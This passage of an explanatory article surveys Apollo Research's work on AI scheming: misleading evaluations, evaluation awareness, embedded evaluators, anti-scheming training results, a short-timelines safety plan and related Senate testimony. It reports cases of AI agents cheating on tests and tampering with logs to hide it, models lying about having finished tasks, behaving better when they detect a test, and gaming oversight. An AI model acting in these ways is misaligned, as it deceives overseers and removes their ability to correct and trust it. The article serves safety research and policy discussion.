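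The measuring tools can also fail. *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, a 2026 report on LessWrong, describes a project in which one standard detector produced a dramatic but false signal of scheming, while another missed a model's response to a harmful situation that was in plain view. The researchers noticed both errors only when they read the transcripts.

### Models that notice the test

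Even a well-built test can give misleading results if the model recognises it as a test. In March 2025 Apollo Research published a study of whether Claude Sonnet 3.7 and other leading models recognised when they were being evaluated. The researchers looked for signs of this in the models' written reasoning and asked models what particular tests were for. They concluded that Sonnet 3.7 often recognised that it was being evaluated.

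Hobbhahn (2025), in a November talk titled *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reported awareness rates of 1 to 2% for Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for an experimental model trained with reinforcement learning. The Sonnet 3.7 figure is low for something said to happen "often", so the talk probably used a narrower measure, such as how often a model raised the subject unasked. More importantly, a model took more harmful covert actions when researchers suppressed its awareness of the test, and fewer when they added awareness. Because the researchers changed the awareness itself, this experiment is better evidence than a simple correlation that awareness makes models behave well. A correlation could have arisen because unrealistic tests also happened to offer few temptations.

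Evaluation awareness has become more common since then. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reported figures from Anthropic's audits of its own models. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant awareness of the test had influenced a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

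Anthropic said little about how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction, and cheema argued that readers need to know this to interpret the safety results. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 of 100 transcripts, and both are among the 57 where awareness played no part. The overall rate is 2%, but the rate without awareness is 3.5%, which may be the better guide to real use. Using that figure assumes that the model would have misbehaved at the same rate in the other 43 situations if it had believed they were real.

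### Why Apollo put evaluations second

Apollo Research's *We Need a Science of Scheming* (January 2026) proposed studying what causes scheming and finding out which causes are likely to weaken, and which will get worse, as companies train models on a larger scale. If the changes were regular enough, researchers might be able to write scaling laws for scheming, as they have for other properties of AI models.

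In May 2026, Apollo Research changed its research priorities, putting the science of scheming first and evaluations second, because tests of today's models "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do" (*Apollo Update May 2026*, 2026). In 2024, Apollo had listed predicting future systems as something a mature field should be able to do, but by 2026 it no longer expected tests alone to make this possible.

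In its new research, Apollo is investigating whether future models will have unwanted preferences by default, and whether training against those preferences will fail. It suspects that reinforcement learning on longer tasks pushes models towards subtle deception and the pursuit of resources, and it is testing whether the problem grows with task length. It is also studying "oversight gaming", in which a model works out what its overseers want to see and acts accordingly. Apollo says this is much easier to study than it was a year earlier, because examples now arise in ordinary training.

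Evaluations still have a part in this plan. Tests across many models can show whether a behaviour is general or specific to one system, and they suggest hypotheses about how current training works. The change is a sensible response to the earlier results, but the predictions of a theory of scheming will also need testing, and those tests will have the same problem of models being aware that they are being tested.

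### Evaluators inside the companies

In July 2026 Apollo Research also called for outside experts to examine whole training runs rather than only the finished model. This would include intermediate versions of the model, the tasks and rewards used to train it, and the developer's response to warning signs. By autumn Apollo was arguing for embedded evaluation, in which evaluators have nearly the same access as employees.

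Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives several reasons why a test just before release is too late or too narrow. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and a misaligned model could do damage during that time, for instance by tampering with its successor. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Evaluation awareness makes the final test even less informative. Apollo's main example was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it traced to a stage of development long before the final version.

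Apollo then set out what an embedded evaluator should check. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) concentrates on subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors aligned and under control. It argues that a developer must be able to make four claims with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
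2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion while the company was using it internally.
4. Monitors would detect any reasoning about subversion.

These claims differ from the safety cases Apollo described in 2024. One of those relied on a model being unable to reason about scheming, another on it being unable to cause serious harm, and a third on controls that would contain it. The new claims do not depend on the model being weak, which makes sense now that models are so capable. Checking most of them requires access to the company, because an outsider with only the finished model can try to provoke subversion but cannot inspect how the model was trained or how the company uses it internally.

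The fourth claim matters a lot because, if monitors would miss subversive reasoning, a clean record of internal use proves little, for the same reason that a low score on a capability test proves little. Monitors mostly read the reasoning that models write out, which Apollo Research expects to become harder to read and less faithful to what the model is doing. The alternative is to look for scheming inside the network, but Apollo says that no existing interpretability technique is robust enough to support a safety case.

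On 16 November 2026, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a trial of this idea, in which six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and examine all four claims. Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

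Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and the choice of evaluators, who also include METR and two other organisations, but argued that it falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI instead decides on access according to what each assessment needs. Apollo wants to do embedded evaluations, so it has a stake in their success, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) openly warned that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. The pilot's terms let Apollo tell the public when limited access has left a question unanswered, but the announcement does not commit OpenAI to changing a training run or delaying a model if Apollo finds a problem.

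## 2025 to 2026: preventing scheming and preparing for short timelines

From late 2024, Hobbhahn wrote more about why models scheme and how developers could stop them. A test can at best show that a model schemes, which leaves both questions open. He thought there might be only two or three years left to answer them.

### Why hard problems could lead to scheming

*Training AI agents to solve hard problems could lead to Scheming* (November 2024), which Hobbhahn wrote with colleagues at Apollo, begins with the claim that the most valuable AI systems would solve problems nobody has solved yet, such as finding a cure for a disease. Nobody can show a model the right steps, because nobody knows them. The model has to try something, learn from the result and choose its next step, repeating this cycle perhaps for months. The post calls the cycle the "science loop".

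Developers can judge such work mainly by its outcome, so they are likely to use outcome-based reinforcement learning. This favours models that plan far ahead and do whatever works, even when their developers have asked them not to. Suppose a developer trains an agent to find new drugs and tells it to ask before using extra computing time. If the agent is rewarded only for the drugs it finds, and it finds more when it uses the extra time without asking, training makes it less likely to ask.

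Goals can also shift during training. Computing power and money help with nearly every hard task, so a model that earns rewards by acquiring them may come to pursue them for their own sake. A model that keeps learning while it works can drift further after its developers have finished testing it. If it also understands its situation, it can infer that they would retrain it or shut it down if they noticed its new goals. Hiding those goals is then the best way to achieve them, even if the model is not malicious.

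The step from habits to goals is the least certain, because a model could learn to cheat on one kind of task without developing a lasting goal that it would protect. The post leaves open how hard it would be to prevent scheming, and acknowledges that simple methods might be enough.

The Hugging Face break-in fits part of the argument. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that OpenAI's agents had found ways to cheat on their tests and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. As the argument predicts, the agents were under pressure to get a result, broke a rule to get it and tried to hide what they had done. But this does not show that they wanted anything beyond a good score.

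### Training models not to scheme

In *Why “training against scheming” is hard*, Hobbhahn (2025) expected developers to try to remove scheming through further training, and thought they should. He also expected this to be harder than training a model to refuse harmful requests. In his view, little in the world pushes a model to become harmful, while every difficult task rewards it for reaching the goal by any means available. This slightly overstates the contrast, since many users try to talk models out of their refusals. But unlike a company that trains a model on difficult tasks, those users usually can't retrain it.

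He compared the model to a stock trader whose most profitable strategies are illegal. The boss forbids them, but bonuses, promotions and status depend on profit. The post describes four ways the training could fail, from least to most serious.

| Failure | In the model | At the trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| The training is too narrow | Scheming falls in the developer's tests but hardly changes in real use | A workshop on the law covers only a few situations |
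| Other goals overwhelm it | Later training on difficult tasks wears the lesson away | The firm holds the workshop once, then pays bonuses on total profit |
| The model exploits a flawed grader | It learns which deceptions the grader misses | Traders split illegal deals into amounts too small to trigger an alert |
| Deceptive alignment | A model that is already misaligned behaves well so that training leaves its goals alone | A trader gives the right answers in interviews and hands over only clean logs |

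Hobbhahn saw an early form of the second failure in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, which sometimes lied about having solved a task. He guessed that the pressure to finish tasks had been stronger than the pressure to be honest. To illustrate the third failure, he imagined a model that writes market reports. People rate its reports higher when they contain precise statistics, and a lie detector catches only impossible numbers, so the model learns to invent plausible statistics.

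One commenter suggested planting opportunities to cheat throughout training and watching closely, so that the trader learns that cheating won't benefit it. This could help against the first three failures, but a deceptively aligned model might learn only to recognise the traps. Hobbhahn had no good answer to this, but he thought detection could become good enough to rule out deceptive alignment in slightly superhuman models. Those models could then help to build better tools for their successors. He called scheming a "fairly solvable problem" that the field was in danger of mishandling.

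Three months later, Apollo and OpenAI published a trial of such training, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). Hobbhahn (2025) said in a talk on the study, *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, that the team worked with two of OpenAI's production models, o3 and o4-mini. The method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. In this trial, the principles prohibited deceiving people and acting covertly.

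The researchers counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test, because scheming itself is hard to observe. Their 26 evaluations covered more than 180 situations and differed from the training material. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

This is good evidence that the training was not too narrow. It helped only partly when the team tried it on models that had deliberately been given hidden goals. The team did not test whether the effect would survive a long period of further training on difficult tasks, and it says that the study does not address deceptive alignment. Even a 0.4% rate could matter at scale, since a model that faced a million comparable situations would act covertly in 4,000 of them.

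The models often wrote that they thought they were being tested, so the researchers could not rule out that evaluation awareness explained part of the improvement. It probably does not explain all of it. If models never acted covertly when they recognised a test, and training changed only how often o3 recognised one, the trained model would have to recognise at least 97% of the tests for the rate of covert actions to fall from 13% to 0.4%. That seems high, but nobody can check it directly, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing.

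### A plan in case AI researchers arrive by 2027

Hobbhahn's concern about time is clearest in *What's the short timeline plan?* (Hobbhahn, 2025), which he posted that January. Its premise is that by 2027 an AI could plausibly replace a top researcher at a leading AI company with no loss of ability. This was also his median forecast, but he asked sceptical readers only to give it more than a 10% chance. He thought that was enough to make it irresponsible for companies to have no detailed public plan. He imagined a company that believed the forecast and would follow his advice, but would not accept a delay of more than three months.

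He set two minimum goals. First, the company must prevent both hostile states and the model itself from copying out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. Second, the first AI that greatly speeds up safety research must not be scheming successfully. If both goals are met, that AI might do a hundred years of safety research in under a year and help make the next model safe.

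Hobbhahn sorted his measures into two layers. The first contains those he considered indispensable, most of which are forms of oversight: keeping models' written reasoning readable, monitoring their reasoning and actions, and limiting the damage they could cause if they were scheming. It also includes better evaluations, stronger security and research on how scheming develops. For example, he suggested searching 100 million real model responses for signs of scheming.

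The second layer contains better alignment training, basic research, openness about safety plans and a kind of safety culture he thought existed only in militaries, if anywhere. He suggested that once AI does most of the work, a company might reasonably dismiss its least trustworthy staff and give the rest more computing power. He compared the whole plan to adding brakes to a car before anyone has thought about seat belts. He admitted the plan was inconsistent in places, since a company that refused a longer delay might also refuse to make sacrifices for readable reasoning.

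The commenter Akash pointed out that the plan assumes governments will not react in time. A plan centred on governments would include briefing senior officials, preparing for emergencies, and deciding what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. Hobbhahn welcomed the idea and asked for a full post on it. Governments have since become more involved. LaCasse reported in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that the heads of several leading AI companies had signed a voluntary testing agreement with the White House. A plan written today would have to include officials from the start.

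Another commenter argued that most of the plan provides backups for alignment but doesn't achieve it. Restrictions work only until a model gets around them, the commenter wrote, and a company in a race may keep using a model that is visibly scheming. A model that can do original research may also rethink what its goals imply, so the commenter wanted far more work on what those goals should be. This objection is strong because Hobbhahn deliberately assumed no breakthroughs in alignment. His plan therefore depends on the first AI that does research being trustworthy, or at least contained, but doesn't include a way to make it trustworthy.

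A third commenter thought Hobbhahn exaggerated when he said that leaving out any first-layer measure would very probably lead to catastrophe. He conceded this and said he meant that the risk would be higher than humanity should accept.

Even if short timelines are likely, it is also not obvious that work aimed at them does the most good. Forethought's research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares a world in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027 with one in which this happens by 2035. It estimates that if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30 to 50% more in the 2035 case, partly because institutions have longer to prepare. Someone would therefore have to reduce the risk of takeover by 30 to 50% more in the 2027 case to do as much good.

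For example, suppose a researcher could cut the risk by three percentage points in the 2027 case and by one point in the 2035 case, and the future is worth 1 unit in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Work aimed at 2027 is then worth about twice as much, 3 against 1.4. If the researcher thinks 2035 is twice as likely, the advantage nearly disappears. Forethought concludes that people who can do useful safety work immediately should probably focus on short timelines, while funders have more influence if timelines are longer. It also says that detailed plans using existing methods are most valuable if time is short, which supports Hobbhahn's decision to write one.

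By late 2026, AI was ahead of his forecast in some ways and behind it in others. He had expected models to reliably complete two-to-four-hour engineering tasks in 2025 and eight-hour tasks in 2026. OpenAI's agents are not yet that reliable, as they succeed on only 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. However, those tasks may be harder than the engineering tasks he had in mind, and staff probably give the agents harder work as the agents improve.

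Coding looks stronger. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, Claude succeeded on 76% of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Hobbhahn expected that in 2026 models would sometimes produce research good enough for a leading machine-learning conference. The best individual results exceed anything he predicted for that year. An unreleased OpenAI model has resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

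2027 now looks somewhat early for AI to match a top researcher, who has to be both brilliant and dependable. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) guessed that there was about a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. Hobbhahn's case for having a plan still holds, because it required only that the chance of short timelines be above 10%.

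### Catastrophe without a single villain

The plan treats a scheming model as the main danger, but *Catastrophe through Chaos*, which Hobbhahn posted the same month, describes a disaster that does not depend on one power-seeking AI. This was his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, though he did not think a catastrophe was the most likely outcome. He had previously imagined something closer to *What failure looks like*, a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in which people gradually lose control to AI systems with the wrong goals.

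In his newer story, AI becomes very powerful while companies race, governments and militaries react in a hurry, and rival countries distrust one another. Researchers have only partly solved alignment and disagree about how well. The disaster might come from misuse, a war, a seizure of power or a misaligned model, and nobody could point to one decision that caused it.

The warning signs in this story are ambiguous, while the benefits are clear. A company that gets a suspicious test result also has a model that earns billions, and a government sees a military advantage that its rivals might get first. Each decision to continue can look reasonable on its own. This makes the scenario harder to prevent than a takeover by one AI, since even a perfect scheming detector would remove only one of the possible causes.

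The response to the Hugging Face break-in partly tests Hobbhahn's prediction. The break-in was unambiguous, and Liu reports that it led to a lawsuit and dominated a Senate hearing in September 2026. According to LaCasse, two senators then announced a bill to make developers liable for hacking by their agents. But at the hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if America did, and Senator Gary Peters also worried that slowing down would put America at a disadvantage. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that a government as controlling as China's would let AI agents operate unchecked. The senators were more willing to punish damage than to slow development, which is close to what Hobbhahn had predicted.

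### Automating, funding and selling safety work

Hobbhahn proposed practical ways to speed up safety research so that it can keep pace with AI. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (April 2025) argues that researchers should start automating with the models they have. He favoured building pipelines, such as one that writes, runs and checks evaluations, because people can automate them piece by piece and swap in better models as they arrive. Researchers who wait for an AI that can do the whole job would have no such pipelines ready and little experience of where the models fail.

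A year later, he proposed $100 million grants for this purpose in *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* (April 2026). That is 200 times the upper end of the starter package he had wanted for new organisations in 2023. Forethought's point that short timelines leave little time to train researchers or start projects is one reason to doubt that so much money could be useful quickly. But Forethought also gives the best argument for spending on automation, which is that once an AI can do a job, a funder can run as many copies as it can pay for without recruiting or training anyone.

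A model could do the safety work badly on purpose. Mistakes in safety research can be hard to spot, and researchers who automate their work have less time to read the results. Large grants therefore make most sense for work that people can check easily, at least until they have better reasons to trust the models.

He proposed customers as the third source of growth. *The case for AGI safety products* (Hobbhahn, 2026) claims that some tools both make AGI safer and earn a profit. He defined AGI as systems that could competently run research projects that would take a human expert six months or longer, and was less sure that the argument holds for superintelligence. He had already noted in 2025 that models that cheat on tasks make worse products, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the problem.

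This works best for failures that customers notice, such as a coding agent that deletes a database. Customers have less reason to pay for protection against a model that does good work for years while waiting for an opportunity, so a company that follows demand could end up working on the easier problems.

Apollo stood to gain from this argument, since it was becoming a public benefit corporation that month, with its own product team. According to Apollo Research, the team's first tools would monitor and control coding agents. The company had raised money in a round led by the venture firm 50Y. To protect its mission, it reserved one of its three board seats, short of a majority, for a director who is independent of Apollo and its funders and is allowed to put the mission ahead of other interests. Kokotajlo was the first to hold this seat.

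In the comments on *The case for AGI safety products*, someone from Fulcrum Research, another safety startup, asked why Apollo had chosen this legal form. Fulcrum had used it too, and its early investors had not seemed to care.

### Testimony to the Senate

On 30 September 2026, Hobbhahn testified at the Senate hearing on rogue AI. He argued that AI's abilities were improving faster than anyone's means of aligning or controlling it, and Hobbhahn supported this with three examples in his account of the testimony:

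- Claude made the code for training a small model run 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.
- Claude led 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.
- An unreleased OpenAI model had produced the machine-checked resolution of Navier–Stokes.

The speedups come from a test that Anthropic repeats with each new model. Tom's Hardware identifies the models as Claude Opus 4 and the then unreleased Mythos Preview. The improvement is about 17-fold, but the task has a clear and quickly measured target, which suits AI well, so the result does not mean that research as a whole goes 17 times faster. The 26% comes from Anthropic's own report on the pace of AI development and is closer to what matters, though it depends on what the company counts as leading. All three figures show that AI is becoming more capable, but none measures alignment,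 so they support only half of his claim.

Senator Gallego asked how far away AI was from communicating in ways that people could no longer interpret, and Liu reports that Hobbhahn answered "Minus 12 months". Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason partly in something other than English the year before. In January 2025, Hobbhahn had written that evidence of this kind would significantly change his view, because his plan relied so much on readable reasoning. He wanted researchers at that time to put serious effort into decoding any such language, but he told the senators that training other models to translate it would be "very brittle" and that no reliable solution existed.

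LaCasse reports his four recommendations to Congress:

1. Require embedded evaluation throughout development.
2. Require monitoring and controls that can prevent harm.
3. Require models to keep a record of their reasoning that people can read.
4. Encourage a science of AI training that makes dangerous behaviour predictable, as in other kinds of engineering.

Apollo would benefit from the first two, since it sells monitoring and wants to do embedded evaluations. The third may be hard to enforce if readable reasoning makes models slower or more expensive. In his 2025 plan, Hobbhahn was willing to accept double the cost for ordinary uses and up to five times the cost where the stakes were high.

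Kokotajlo, who testified beside him, wanted Congress to go further. He said OpenAI and Anthropic each use around half of their computing power for AI research and development, and he suggested cutting this to perhaps 10%, which would slow the race to automate research. None of Hobbhahn's recommendations would directly limit how fast the companies develop AI.
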